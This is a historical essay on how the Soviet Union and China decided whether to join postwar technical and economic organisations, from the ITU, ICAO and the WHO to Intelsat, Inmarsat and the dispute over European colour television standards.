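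The U.S. Naval Institute (1976) reported that the United States was already using existing national law to apply parts of the 1973 convention to foreign tankers in its ports before it had sent the convention to the Senate. MARPOL 73/78 took effect in October 1983, and the Soviet Union accepted it within weeks. By then, any large Soviet tanker that called at a port in a MARPOL country would have had to meet the rules whether or not Moscow accepted them.

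## What membership asked of states, and what the refused organisations asked

The ITU, ICAO and IMCO mostly asked little of governments, although the tanker rules could cost a shipowner a great deal. A government that disliked a particular rule could usually decline it and remain a member. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the trade agreement GATT asked for more, and the Soviet Union never joined them. The demands of membership don't explain the whole pattern, because the World Health Organization (WHO) asked for about as little as ICAO did, and Moscow still left it in 1949.

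### Rules a government could decline

Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a government can notify as many differences from ICAO's standards as it likes, and nobody has to approve them. When the Council amends a standard, a government that won't follow the change has sixty days to give notice. The Council then informs the other members.

The right to differ has two limits. Over the high seas, ICAO's rules of the air apply to everyone, since no government owns that airspace. And if an aircraft or a pilot falls short of an international standard, the certificate must list the shortfall, and that aircraft or pilot may fly to another country only with that country's permission. So a difference may restrict international flights but not domestic ones.

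Governments could opt out of ITU rules when they signed. The 1947 convention, which the United Nations yearbook prints in full, ends with eighteen statements by individual signatories. The United States, which had the world's largest telephone network, declined the telegraph regulations, the telephone regulations and an additional set of radio regulations. More than a dozen other countries, most in Latin America, entered similar statements. The Soviet Union did not refuse any of the regulations in its statement.

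An IMO member could still choose not to ratify a convention, but the 1974 version of SOLAS made it a little harder to decline later changes to the rules. Technical amendments now take effect on a set date unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage, object. A government that does nothing is bound by the amendment, but one that objects in time does not have to apply it.

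### Armed forces

The Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft. Article 3 excludes state aircraft, which include any aircraft "used in military, customs and police services". State aircraft may not enter another country without permission, and governments must have "due regard" for the safety of civil flights when they write rules for their state aircraft. The classification depends on how an aircraft is used, so the same Antonov transport could fall under the convention while carrying mail and outside it while carrying troops.

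The ITU's Article 47 gave members "their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations". Military stations were supposed to follow the rules on distress calls, interference and frequencies only "so far as possible". SOLAS leaves out warships and troopships.

These exemptions probably mattered more to the superpowers than anything else in the treaties. In 1947, neither would have let an international body set rules for its bombers' radio links, and a treaty that required this would have had far fewer members. But the exemptions also left the equipment each side feared most outside the rules.

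### Votes, languages and penalties

The Soviet Union had three votes in the ITU, and the colonial powers had extra votes too. In the list of 78 members attached to the 1947 convention, Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Belgium and Portugal each had a second seat for overseas territories, and France had two such seats. The Soviet Union thought it had too few votes, and protested in a statement that the list left out Mongolia and the three Baltic republics, which it had annexed in 1940. Adding them would have raised the Soviet group from three votes to seven.

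Members also chose how much to pay, from 1 unit to 30. For the radio service in 1948, the Soviet Union chose 25 units, Ukraine 15 and Byelorussia 5. Together they paid about 5% of the total and held just under 4% of the votes. The United States and its territories paid 60 units and had two votes. Paying more gave a member no extra votes or other formal influence.

Language was only a modest attraction for the Soviet Union. Russian was one of the ITU's five official languages, so the union published its treaties in Russian. But interpreters at its meetings worked only between English, French and Spanish, and a delegation that wanted to speak Russian had to arrange its own. Russian is still an official language of the IMO but not one of its three working languages. ICAO's members did not adopt an official Russian text of the Chicago Convention until 1977. According to ICAO, that text came into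 force on 16 September 1999, almost eight years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

The ITU's registration board could not impose penalties, and under the convention governments were only asked to "inform each other of infringements". Either side in a dispute could start arbitration, in which each side named one arbitrator and those two named a third, but the procedure had no provision for a side that refused to name one. Governments could stop private messages, and they could suspend their whole international service indefinitely if they told the other members, so the rules left room for Soviet censorship. ICAO had somewhat stronger powers on paper, because its Council could rule on disputes and its Assembly could suspend the vote of a government that ignored a ruling.

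### What the IMF, the World Bank and GATT asked

The IMF and the World Bank came out of a conference at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. The Fund was to keep exchange rates stable and lend to members short of foreign currency, and the Bank was to lend for reconstruction and development. Soviet delegates helped to draft both charters. According to Jacobson's *The Soviet Union, the UN and World Trade* (1958), they showed little interest in the broad aims. They wanted to know what membership would cost, how much credit they could get, how far the organisations could control the Soviet economy, and how far Moscow could control the organisations. They won some concessions, but the basic design stayed the same.

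The Fund gave each member 250 votes plus one for every $100,000 of its quota, the sum it paid in. The Soviet quota was to be $1.2 billion, the third largest, and the American one $2.75 billion, which would have given Moscow about 12% of the votes and Washington 28%. Moscow's share would have been three times its share in the ITU, so the common complaint that weighted voting shut the Soviet Union out is only half right. The main difficulty was that Moscow could not block changes to the quotas, which required a four-fifths majority. The United States could block them alone, but the Soviet Union would have had only about 16% of the votes even with Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia. Moscow later turned down the satellite consortium Intelsat, where votes also depended on money.

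The Fund's demands for information were probably harder to accept. Members had to report their gold reserves, gold production, foreign trade, balance of payments and national income. The Soviet government treated its gold output and reserves as state secrets. Members also needed the Fund's agreement for large exchange-rate changes, but one of the concessions exempted changes that did not affect other members' trade. This exemption would have suited the rouble.

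The Fund could also punish its members. Czechoslovakia, a founding member, stayed in after the communists took power. In 1953 it changed the value of its currency without consulting the Fund, and it stopped supplying the required information. The Fund made it withdraw at the end of 1954. Poland had already left in 1950. No ITU member faced a comparable penalty for jamming.

Still, some communist states accepted the terms. Romania joined both the Fund and the Bank in 1972, while still a member of the Warsaw Pact, and Hungary followed in 1982. Both wanted loans. The Soviet Union had much less use for the Fund, because the rouble could not be exchanged abroad and the state decided what the country imported.

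Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which dates from 1947, promised to lower import duties and to treat all other members' goods alike. Neither promise means much when a ministry decides every import, because it can cut a duty to zero and still buy nothing. Poland, which joined in 1967, instead undertook to increase its imports from members by 7% a year. The Soviet Union had supported the first UN resolution on a trade organisation in 1946, Jacobson notes, but did not attend the conferences in London, Geneva and Havana that followed. The agreement assumed a market economy, so Moscow would have had to change how it traded or negotiate a special arrangement as Poland did. Voting rules cannot explain its absence, since GATT gave every member one vote and did not weight votes by money.

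| | Votes | Information | Rules inside the country | Inspection | Soviet choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | One each, three for Moscow | Frequencies that could interfere abroad | Few; armed forces exempt | None | Stayed in throughout |
| ICAO | One each | Airfields, air traffic, notified differences | Standards a member could decline | None until the 1990s | Joined 1970 |
| IMCO | One each | Mainly fleet size and safety laws | Only conventions it ratified | By foreign ports | Joined 1958 |
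| IMF and World Bank | Weighted by money | Gold, trade, payments, national income | Limits on exchange rates and currency controls | Consultations; checks on how borrowers spent loans | Never joined |
| GATT | One each | Tariffs and trade rules | Equal treatment of foreign suppliers | None | Never joined |
| WHO | One each | Health statistics, outbreaks | Regulations a member could reject | None without an invitation | Joined 1948, left 1949, back 1957 |

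### Why Moscow left the World Health Organization

This record is often read as showing that "technical" bodies attract rivals and "political" ones repel them. The WHO is the obvious test, because fighting malaria sounds apolitical. The Soviet Union joined in 1948, before the United States did, and one official told Time that there had never been "any East-West what-not" in the organisation.

In February 1949 the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Byelorussia each sent a telegram saying that they no longer considered themselves members of the WHO. Press' *Soviet Leaves U.N. Agency* (1949) reported their complaints that the organisation was doing too little to control disease and spread medical knowledge, and that its "swollen administrative machinery" cost members too much. Brock Chisholm, the Canadian who ran the WHO, answered that it had been at work for only a few months. The complaint about cost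 is hard to take seriously, because the three governments' share for the year was £87,500 of a £1 million budget and, according to the same report, Moscow had never paid a subscription.

The Soviet Union also complained that Britain and the United States ran the WHO. Historians have mostly treated its withdrawal as a by-product of the Cold War, but 노경덕 (2024), in the Korean study *소련의 국제보건기구(WHO) 탈퇴 배경 재고*, points out that this leaves much unexplained. Moscow stayed in the United Nations, where the confrontation was sharper. It had joined the WHO in 1948, the year of the Berlin blockade, and left in a year when its diplomacy was somewhat milder.

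The study looks instead at what had happened to Soviet medicine. Nina Klyueva and Grigory Roskin, a married couple, had been testing whether a blood parasite could shrink tumours. In June 1946 the American ambassador visited their laboratory and then proposed joint research, and that autumn a deputy health minister took the manuscript of their book to the United States. In January 1947 Andrei Zhdanov, who supervised ideology for the party, summoned everyone involved and asked how the knowledge had got out. That June a "court of honour" tried the couple for three days before hundreds of doctors and found them guilty of acting against the state. A new law then set a sentence of eight to twelve years in a labour camp for disclosing state secrets, which included discoveries in medicine and every other field of science.

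The argument is that, in this climate, an organisation for exchanging medical knowledge looked like a place where secrets leaked out and foreign influence came in. This explains the timing better than the Cold War alone, since the campaign peaked in 1949. But the evidence is the mood among officials and doctors, which does not show why the leadership decided as it did. The secrecy law also covered radio engineering, yet Soviet engineers kept meeting foreigners at the ITU.

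The telegrams' complaint about medical knowledge had some substance too. In January 1949 the WHO met with Ukraine, Byelorussia, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Yugoslavia to plan penicillin factories. *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO* (Barber, 2024) describes how the plans stalled when the United States refused export licences for the extraction machines. Poland cited those machines when it left in 1950, and Romania complained that the organisation did too little to spread scientific progress. The American refusal better explains these later exits than it does the Soviet one, which came within weeks of the January meeting. Moscow's demand for openness in medicine was also somewhat inconsistent, since it was threatening its own scientists with labour camps for practising it.

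Leaving the WHO cost states almost nothing. Its constitution had no withdrawal clause, so it went on counting the absentees as members, according to the United Nations' *The World Health Organization (WHO)*. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* reports that the WHO called them "inactive". In July 1955 a Soviet delegate said his government would return because the WHO was now doing valuable work. *World Health Organisation* (Press, 1955) put the Soviet Union's unpaid dues at about $3.7 million. The next year the members agreed to charge returning states in full for the years in which they had taken part and only 5% for the others, according to *World Health Organization*, a summary of the 1956 session. If most of the Soviet debt came from the years of absence, the token payment was less than $200,000. Soviet delegates attended the annual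 assembly again in May 1957, after eight years away, the United Nations reported.

### What a better rule would look like

The Soviet exit from the WHO shows that a technical subject was not enough to keep Moscow in. The Soviet Union also never joined the Food and Agriculture Organization, whose work was as practical as fighting malaria and depended on farm statistics. Yet it stayed in the United Nations, the most political of these bodies, where it had a veto in the Security Council.

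States' choices depended more on what they would lose by being absent than on what membership asked of them. A Soviet government outside the WHO lost some advice and some cheap supplies. It could still quarantine travellers and vaccinate its population, and no foreign port turned away a Soviet ship because Moscow had stopped taking part in the WHO. Outside the ITU it would have lost its claim to frequencies it used every day. Even a small new drawback to membership, such as a fear of contact with foreign doctors, could therefore be enough to make it leave the WHO but not the ITU. This also explains why Moscow walked out of the WHO, which had no provision for withdrawal, but stayed in the ITU, which allowed members to leave on one year's notice, even after rejecting the 1951 frequency plan.

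The Soviet return to the WHO also fits this explanation, though less closely. After Stalin's death, contact with foreign doctors became less dangerous, and membership became more useful because the WHO gave Moscow an audience among poorer countries that wanted help. But the Soviet Union was joining or rejoining several UN bodies in those years, so a general change of policy explains the return about equally well.

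### The limit on what an organisation can ask

If a state joins only when it would lose more by staying out than by joining, an organisation that wants every rival inside can't demand more than the most self-sufficient of them would lose by staying out. Suppose one power would lose 150 a year by staying out and another would lose 60. Both will join if following the rules loses each of them 50. If the organisation tightens the rules until each loses 100, the second power will leave, or never join.

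Opt-outs partly avoid the trade-off between strict rules and wide membership. The organisation can write strict rules and let the second power decline half of them. It then has both strict rules and the second power as a member, but the declined rules don't apply to the state that found them hardest, which is often the one whose practice the other members most wanted to change. The military exemptions are the extreme case because they apply to every member.

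The IMF, by contrast, asked a lot of its members, enforced its terms against Czechoslovakia, and did without the Soviet Union for as long as that country existed. Whether that was a failure depends on what one wanted from the IMF. Its rules mattered to the members it had, and a system of exchange rates among market economies could work without the rouble, but governments could not have kept radio free of interference without the Soviet Union.

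### Did weak rules produce compliance anyway?

Defenders of the ICAO model reply that a rule can change behaviour without a penalty, because governments dislike publicising shortfalls in their airline safety. The law scholar Jianyun Huang, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), argues that members adopted ICAO's standards almost universally because Article 38 obliges them to declare any differences to the other members.

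This is plausible, and most countries clearly do run their international flights in much the way ICAO prescribes. But notices under Article 38 are poor evidence of compliance, because a government that has notified no differences may follow every standard or may never have checked. For about fifty years ICAO largely accepted what its members reported without checking it.

That changed because other governments stopped believing it. In 1992 the United States began to check whether countries whose airlines flew to American airports supervised those airlines to ICAO's standards, and to restrict the airlines of countries that failed. ICAO started its own assessments a few years later, at first only for governments that asked, and made them compulsory in 1999. Auditors go through a long list of questions on subjects such as a country's aviation laws, inspectors, pilot licensing and airworthiness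 checks, and the score is the share of satisfactory answers. In 2006 aviation officials agreed that the results should be public and that ICAO should name the governments that refused.

The worldwide average rose slowly through the 2010s and into the early 2020s, staying between 60% and 70%. The score measures a government's ability to supervise aviation, so an airline in a low-scoring country may still fly safely. Even so, the average fits the claim of near-universal adoption only loosely. Most governments have most of the system in place, but a sizeable minority signed up to standards they lack the staff or the laws to enforce. The audits suggest that publicity helps, but it is hard to say how much, because a government with a bad score also had to worry about the American restrictions and, from 2006, a European Union list of banned airlines.

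Russia is a rare case where the two pressures did not act together. In 2022 ICAO recorded a "significant safety concern" against Russia for letting airlines fly aircraft leased from abroad on Russian certificates while the aircraft were still on foreign registers. The airlines kept flying them. Western governments had already closed their airspace to Russian aircraft because of the invasion of Ukraine, so the airlines stood to lose few additional routes from ICAO's finding.

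## Satellites and colour television: where the blocs built separate systems

Both superpowers eventually belonged to the same international organisations for radio, aviation and shipping. In satellite communication and colour television they ended up with separate systems, although engineers in both fields could see the advantages of a single one.

### Intelsat and Intersputnik

In August 1964 a group of mostly Western governments, led by the United States, founded Intelsat to own and run satellites for international telephone calls and television. Any member of the ITU could join. Members invested roughly in proportion to how much they expected to use the system, and votes on the governing body were allocated according to investment. Comsat, a private company that the US Congress had created, had a share of about 61% at the start and also managed the satellites. The Soviet Union made few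 international calls, so its share would probably have been only 1 or 2%. It would have had almost no say in how an American company ran a system it was helping to pay for.

The Soviet Union could also build its own satellite system. Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, was launched on 6 April 1965, and the first Soviet Molniya communications satellite followed seventeen days later. Molniya used an elongated, steeply tilted orbit because a satellite above the equator sits too low in the sky to serve the Soviet far north well. That was a good technical reason to build a separate domestic system, but not to refuse to join Intelsat.

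The same month, Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, invited other communist governments to work together on satellite communication. Their talks led to Intersputnik, whose treaty they signed in Moscow on 15 November 1971. According to Downing's *Cooperation and Competition in Satellite Communication*, each member state had one vote on the board, decisions needed a two-thirds majority, and a member that objected in writing was not bound. The West German lawyer Wulf von Kries argued in 1973 that the equal votes meant little, since only the Soviet Union could supply satellites and rockets. The Soviet jurist Vladlen Vereshchetin replied that the director-general answered to the whole board. This was true, but it didn't answer von Kries's objection, because the board couldn't launch anything without Moscow.

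Intersputnik was cheaper to use than Intelsat. In 1981 an hour of television cost a ground station 2,400 gold francs (a unit for settling international telecommunications bills) on Intersputnik and 6,400 on Intelsat. Intersputnik charged 990 for the first ten minutes and 28.2 for each further minute, while Intelsat charged 2,500 and 78. Ground stations for the Soviet satellites were also cheaper to build, because the satellites carried larger transponders, which receive a signal and send it back down. The Soviet Union paid the initial cost of building and launching the satellites. Even so, by 1984 Intersputnik had only fourteen members, while Intelsat had 108.

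The two systems always had some links. The ITU's frequency rules covered both, and Cuba and Algeria used both. In 1971 Moscow and Washington agreed to route their emergency hotline over one Intelsat circuit and one Molniya circuit, with earth stations for both systems in each country. The Intelsat station in the Soviet Union let Soviet officials communicate through that system without their country becoming a member.

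*Soviet Space Cooperation*, an extract from a 1989 US Senate committee print, describes the Soviet Union as by the 1980s a regular "non-owner user" of Intelsat that sent observers to its meetings. It also says that only the Soviet Union, East Germany and North Korea had not used their right to join. That can't be a correct count of non-members, because Intelsat had far fewer members than the ITU.

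Moscow considered joining Intelsat. The organization's director-general, Richard Colino, visited in March 1985, and his deputy tried to calm American fears that Soviet membership would leak technology. Members had no automatic access to Intelsat's activities, he said, and the Soviet Union would get no quota of staff posts. It could invest, earn a return and cast one vote in the assembly of governments. Later that year the two sides signed a memorandum, but it only restated the rights a non-owner user already had. Four years later the Soviet Union still had not joined. It could already buy the service, so membership would have added only a small investment and a small vote.

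### Inmarsat and the rescue satellites

Moscow behaved quite differently over satellites for ships. Governments negotiated a maritime satellite organisation, Inmarsat, through IMCO, which the Soviet Union had joined in 1958, and concluded its convention in London on 3 September 1976. The Soviet Union accepted on 13 March 1979, a month after the United States signed. The *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* (United Nations, 1979) would take effect only once states with 95% of the initial investment had joined. The Soviet group held about 11%, so its refusal would have blocked the treaty unless other members took over its share, which the rules allowed after two years.

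Ships of all nations could use Inmarsat's satellites, whether or not their governments had joined, so a Soviet captain could have telephoned home without the Soviet Union paying a share. But the land stations that connected ships to the telephone network normally had to be on a member's territory. If the Soviet Union had stayed out, every call from its ships would have gone through a station in a foreign country. The Soviet Union finished its own land station, in Odessa, in 1983.

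Votes on Inmarsat's Council were weighted by investment, as in Intelsat, but no member could normally cast more than 25%. Substantive decisions needed a majority of Council members holding two-thirds of the votes. By the mid-1980s the United States had 23% and the Soviet Union 14%, the second-largest stake, so the two could block a decision together but not alone.

The Soviet stake was much larger than it would have been in Intelsat, partly because of how Inmarsat measured use. Inmarsat credited half of each call to the country where the call reached land and half to the country whose flag the ship flew. This favoured states with few international telephone calls but large trading fleets. Liberia had one of the world's largest fleets but started with only 0.1%, because a special rule let countries whose traffic came almost entirely from their ships ask for a small share. The Soviet group's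 starting share of 11% was well above its fleet's share of world tonnage, so Moscow had probably agreed to invest more than the size of its fleet alone would suggest.

The fourth arrangement had no shares. Ships and aircraft in trouble can switch on a radio beacon. A passing satellite picks up the signal, and a ground station works out the beacon's position from the apparent shift in its frequency as the satellite passes. In 1979 the Soviet merchant marine ministry agreed with the American, French and Canadian agencies to make their rescue satellites work with the same beacons. The Soviet half was called COSPAS and the Western half SARSAT. The first satellite, which was Soviet, was launched in June 1982, when relations were very bad, and by the end of July 1984 the system had helped to save 200 people. Each side kept its own satellites and gained from the other's, because more satellites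 overhead meant a shorter wait for rescue.

| | Intelsat | Intersputnik | Inmarsat | COSPAS-SARSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1964 | Signed 1971, in force 1972 | Signed 1976, in force 1979 | Agreed 1979, first satellite 1982 |
| Votes | By investment on the board; one each in the assembly | One each | By investment on the Council, normally up to 25%; one each in the assembly | None; four agencies cooperate |
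| Largest stakes at the start | United States about 61% | No weighted votes; Soviet satellites | United States 17%, Britain 12%, Soviet group 11% | No shares |
| Soviet role | Non-owner user with observers | Founder and supplier | Second-largest investor by the mid-1980s | One of four partners |

The best explanation for why the Soviet Union joined Inmarsat but not Intelsat is how much say it would have in each. It helped write Inmarsat's rules and was one of its three largest investors from the start, while in Intelsat it would have been a minor shareholder in an organisation Washington had designed. Weighted voting and a dislike of private business don't explain the choice, because both organisations had weighted voting and Comsat, a private company, invested for the United States in both. Better relations don't explain it either, because the Soviet Union was still refusing to join Intelsat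 in the year it joined Inmarsat. Practical need may explain some of the difference, however, since the Soviet Union already had satellites for ordinary calls, but its ships sailed everywhere and wanted a service that worked everywhere.

### How Europe failed to agree on colour television

A television set has to match the signal it receives, so broadcasting looks like a textbook coordination problem. Europe had already failed to agree on a single standard for black and white. In Stockholm in 1948, the ITU's expert radio committee, known by its French initials CCIR, considered a 625-line picture that a Soviet engineer had developed from the American 525-line one. The Soviet Union and most of Europe, East and West, adopted it. The holdouts were two Western allies, Britain, which kept its pre-war 405 lines, and France, which chose 819.

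Engineers made colour television by adding two colour signals to the black-and-white picture. The American system, NTSC, sends both at once on a single carrier wave, and the timing of the wave determines the hue. If a long cable disturbs the timing, faces can turn green. The West German system, PAL, does the same but reverses one of the signals on every other line, so the errors roughly cancel out. The French system, SECAM, sends only one colour signal per line, and the set stores it until the other arrives on the next line. According to *Europe*, a 1965 article in Time, only 5% of the parts differed.

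The CCIR tried to choose one colour television system at a meeting in Vienna from 24 March to 7 April 1965. Two days before it opened, France and the Soviet Union signed an agreement under which Soviet television would use SECAM and the two countries would continue developing it together. Pfeil found in *Der Platz der wissenschaftlich-technologischen Beziehungen im Prozeß der Europäischen Integration* that France told West Germany only three days before signing, although a 1963 treaty committed them to consult each other. In Vienna, 22 delegations favoured SECAM, 12 PAL and 6 NTSC, and three gave no opinion. Britain backed NTSC, the American system, on instructions from Tony Benn, the minister responsible for broadcasting (Hansard, 1965).

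The next meeting, in Oslo in the summer of 1966, went no better. By then 15 delegations preferred SECAM, 12 preferred PAL, which Britain now supported, and 3 preferred SECAM IV, a newer Franco-Soviet version. George Brown, an American delegate from the electronics company RCA, described the bargaining in *What Happened at Oslo?* (Radio-Electronics, 1967). France proposed that everyone spend a year perfecting SECAM IV and adopt the existing SECAM if that failed. West Germany said that changing its position would mean consulting five or ten agencies at home and take nearly a year, and Britain said much the same. The chairman had a small group write up the features of each system, and the meeting recommended none of them.

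A majority vote would not have settled the matter, because the CCIR could only give advice. Countries could also manage without a common system. A family in Lyon needed a television that worked with French transmitters but rarely one that worked with German ones, so the pressure to use the same system was strong within a country and weak across its borders. Each government could therefore hold out for its own system without cutting off its viewers.

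### Why Moscow took SECAM

The Soviet leadership wanted colour broadcasts by 1967, the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution, and needed foreign equipment to do it, according to Time. Suppliers competed for the order. The French information minister, Alain Peyrefitte, went to Moscow in January 1965 with technicians who demonstrated SECAM, while RCA sent a mobile colour studio around Europe, including Russia. France had also recently made trade concessions. Charles de Gaulle wanted to show that France could deal with Moscow independently of Washington. Buying the French system let the Soviet Union encourage that independence and avoid relying on an American or West German system.

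There was also a technical case for SECAM, because Soviet signals had to travel very long distances between studios and transmitters and SECAM tolerates timing errors. Brown disputed this, saying that NTSC had crossed more than a thousand miles of Soviet microwave links with little damage and that the French had tried the same with SECAM and failed. But RCA stood to gain if NTSC won, so his account is not neutral. He also thought that Moscow would never accept a German system so soon after the war, which is plausible but only his opinion. The deadline and the French offer are probably enough to explain the choice.

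France wanted the agreement to spread SECAM beyond the Soviet Union. *The CCIR, the standards and the TV sets' market in France (1948-1985)* quotes a note by Peyrefitte's adviser Philippe Olivier, who expected the other communist countries, including East Germany, to follow the Soviet choice. West Germany would then have to follow too, and PAL would collapse. The first half of the plan largely worked, though Romania later chose PAL and West Germany kept it. East Germany signed a SECAM licence in May 1969 and began colour broadcasts that October, after Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, had asked Paris to consider German interests.

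### Converters

A programme made in one system could still reach viewers of the other if someone converted it. Conversion between the United States and Europe was difficult because their pictures had different numbers of lines and were shown at different rates per second. The equipment was complicated and expensive, and it could blur the picture. PAL and SECAM countries in continental Europe nearly all used 625 lines and 25 pictures a second, so a broadcaster only had to decode the colour and re-encode it. One converter at a broadcasting centre could serve millions of unmodified sets.

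Television news shows how little the border between the systems mattered. Western European broadcasters exchanged news items through Eurovision, and Eastern European ones through Intervision. In 1981 Intervision took 5,440 of the 6,410 items that Eurovision offered, or 85%. Eurovision took 415 of Intervision's 5,395, or 8%. A technical barrier would have hindered exchange in both directions, so the difference must have come from what editors wanted to show. A Soviet broadcasting official blamed political prejudice, while Western broadcasters would probably have called the Eastern items dull.

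West German programmes reached most of East Germany, but SECAM sets showed them in black and white, so viewers needed converters to watch them in colour. According to EncycloReader, an online encyclopedia, people bought PAL decoders for their sets, and state factories later offered sets that handled both systems. In France, a subsidiary of the Dutch company Philips was making sets for both by 1975, after integrated circuits had made the extra parts cheap. The split lasted for decades partly because equipment that handled both systems kept getting cheaper.

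### Commerce or rivalry?

Commercial interests explain much of the split in colour television. The fiercest opponents in Vienna and Oslo were France and West Germany, which belonged to the same alliance and the same Common Market. French officials said openly that they wanted protection. Wladimir Porché, the head of French broadcasting in the 1950s, called the 819-line standard a "technical bolt" that would work better than a customs duty. Olivier noted in 1965 that German sets cost 25 to 30% less to make than French ones, so a shared system would expose French factories to competition they could not yet survive. Imports made up only 6% of the colour sets sold in France in 1970 and 19% in 1976. France also earned about 500 million francs from SECAM on research that had cost 100 million, partly because PAL used some of the French patents. The historian Andreas Fickers argues that the French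 and German patent owners both had an interest in keeping two systems.

French consumers paid for some of this. In 1967 the average television set in France cost 80% more than in West Germany, though the 819-line standard and small factories explain part of the gap. The Soviet market disappointed French industry too, because the Soviet Union and its allies built their own sets and paid no licence fees.

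Governments still used political tools to win these markets. In 1966 a Norwegian negotiator told the head of the German firm Telefunken that France had offered to approve a contract linked to NATO's early-warning system if Norway adopted SECAM. Norway refused. Commercial and political explanations of France's behaviour are therefore hard to separate, though this rivalry was mostly between France and West Germany.

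The commercial view is weaker for satellites. It explains why the Soviet Union, with few calls to the West, had little to gain from owning part of Intelsat, and why poorer countries liked Intersputnik's prices. But the Soviet Union charged less than half of Intelsat's rates while paying for the satellites itself, which makes little commercial sense. When an American-built Indian satellite failed in 1982, Moscow let India use a Soviet satellite for free for nearly a year, and Downing thinks competition for influence in poorer countries was part of the reason.

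Rivalry also blocked a sale that made commercial sense. In 1983 the Soviet Union offered to launch an Inmarsat satellite on its Proton rocket for about $24 million, against $28 million for an American rocket and $30 million for a French one, with a second launch at half price if the first failed. But Western satellites contained American parts, and the US government would not let them be sent to a Soviet launch site. Inmarsat first used a Proton in 1996, almost five years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

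## China: a contested seat first, influence over standards later

In October 1971 the UN General Assembly decided that the People's Republic of China was the government that represented China. The debate hardly touched on radio, shipping or aviation, but the decision led to Beijing's seats in the ITU, IMCO and ICAO, which it took up at its own pace.

### The vote of October 1971

The Assembly considered two rival plans. Albania, Algeria and 21 other states wanted to give Beijing the Chinese seat and expel the delegates of Chiang Kai-shek, the president in Taipei. The United States wanted to give Beijing China's place on the Security Council and let Taipei keep a seat in the Assembly. Beijing had already refused this in August, when its foreign ministry said it would have "absolutely nothing to do with the United Nations" if the organisation adopted any version of two Chinas. The United Nations'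 *Political and security questions* records the votes of 25 October.

| Motion | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone the voting | 53 | 56 | 19 |
| Take the American procedural text first | 61 | 53 | 15 |
| Require a two-thirds majority to remove Taipei | 55 | 59 | 15 |
| Vote separately on the expulsion clause | 51 | 61 | 16 |
| Seat Beijing and expel Taipei (Resolution 2758) | 76 | 35 | 17 |

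Taipei's delegation walked out before the final vote, and the Assembly never voted on the American plan for two seats. The final tally would have met the two-thirds rule anyway, with two votes to spare, but some governments probably voted for Beijing once they knew it would win. Britain, France, Canada and the Soviet Union all voted for Beijing, though Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their common border two years earlier.

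Resolution 2758 expelled Chiang's representatives from their place at the UN "and in all the organizations related to it", but the General Assembly could not legally expel them from all those organisations by itself. UNICEF and other bodies inside the UN applied the resolution automatically, but each specialised agency had to act on its own, as *Representation of China Within the United Nations System* (1972) explains. UNESCO's board recognised Beijing within four days. The World Meteorological Organization held a postal ballot. The World Bank and the IMF acknowledged the letter about the resolution and passed it on or filed it.

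### What Beijing required in each organisation

At the ITU, the secretary-general sent the resolution to the chairman of the governing council on 29 October 1971, and the council gave Beijing the seat the following May. Beijing's delegates signed the union's new convention at its 1973 conference in Torremolinos, Spain, but with a reservation. In the ITU's *Final Protocol to the International Telecommunication Convention* (1973), they declined to be bound by the convention's provisions on assigning radio frequencies and recording the positions of geostationary satellites.

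These satellites stay above one point on the equator, so good positions are limited, and the states that launched first were filling them. China had no such satellite until 1984. As a latecomer, it had little reason to endorse a first-come, first-served system, and it lost nothing by entering a reservation. In most of the rest of its statement, China attacked the governments in Phnom Penh, Saigon and Seoul, whose right to sign for their countries it disputed.

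At IMCO, Beijing's declaration of March 1973 voided Taipei's membership and, according to the United Nations Treaty Series, Taipei's acceptance of "related conventions and regulations". Beijing would therefore decide for itself which shipping treaties to accept.

ICAO's Council recognised Beijing on 19 November 1971, but Beijing did not take up its seat until February 1974, almost 27 months later. It then set two conditions, which WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, reproduces in its treaty database. The first was that foreign aircraft on unscheduled flights would have to apply in advance, wait for approval, and keep to an assigned route and airport. The Chicago Convention gives such flights a qualified right to enter without prior permission, which Poland had resisted in 1946. The second was that the chapter on disputes and penalties must not infringe China's sovereignty. Beijing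 did much the same with a later aviation treaty, the Tokyo Convention on offences aboard aircraft. In a letter to ICAO, preserved in the FCO Hong Kong Department's *Involvement of Hong Kong in air services agreements* (1979), it opted out of the clause on settling disputes and declared Taipei's ratification void.

WIPO's record also shows that Taipei withdrew from the Chicago Convention in May 1950, effective a year later, and ratified it again in December 1953. By recognising the original 1946 ratification, Beijing in effect treated Taipei as never having been entitled to take China out of ICAO or bring it back.

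### Technical need or recognition?

Before it had any of these seats, China relied on bilateral agreements and intermediaries for its foreign links. Pakistan's airline began flying to Shanghai in 1964 and Air France in 1966, under bilateral agreements of the kind the Soviet Union used. China's own airline flew only to a few neighbouring countries. At sea, a joint company with Poland had carried Chinese cargo on Polish-flagged ships since 1951, and companies in Hong Kong ran other ships for Beijing under flags of convenience. China founded its own ocean shipping line in 1961.

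China used the radio spectrum heavily from outside the ITU, although radio should have been harder to manage that way. By 1970 Radio Peking was broadcasting over 1,200 hours a week to foreign listeners, behind only the Soviet and American stations. That April China's first satellite broadcast the tune "The East Is Red" on 20,009 kilocycles, two kilocycles from the distress frequency that ITU members had set aside for spacecraft in 1963. In February 1972, three months before Beijing gained its ITU seat, American networks sent live television of Richard Nixon's visit through an Intelsat satellite.

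China's 22 years without a seat count against the prediction that even a hostile state will want a place in the body that records frequencies. I think it is fair to keep the prediction but add a condition about what membership requires. Beijing would not sit beside Taipei, and most governments would not remove Taipei, so Beijing could have joined only by giving up its claim to be the only China. That claim mattered more to it than avoiding interference. Once the UN General Assembly had voted to seat Beijing instead of Taipei, joining required almost no concession.

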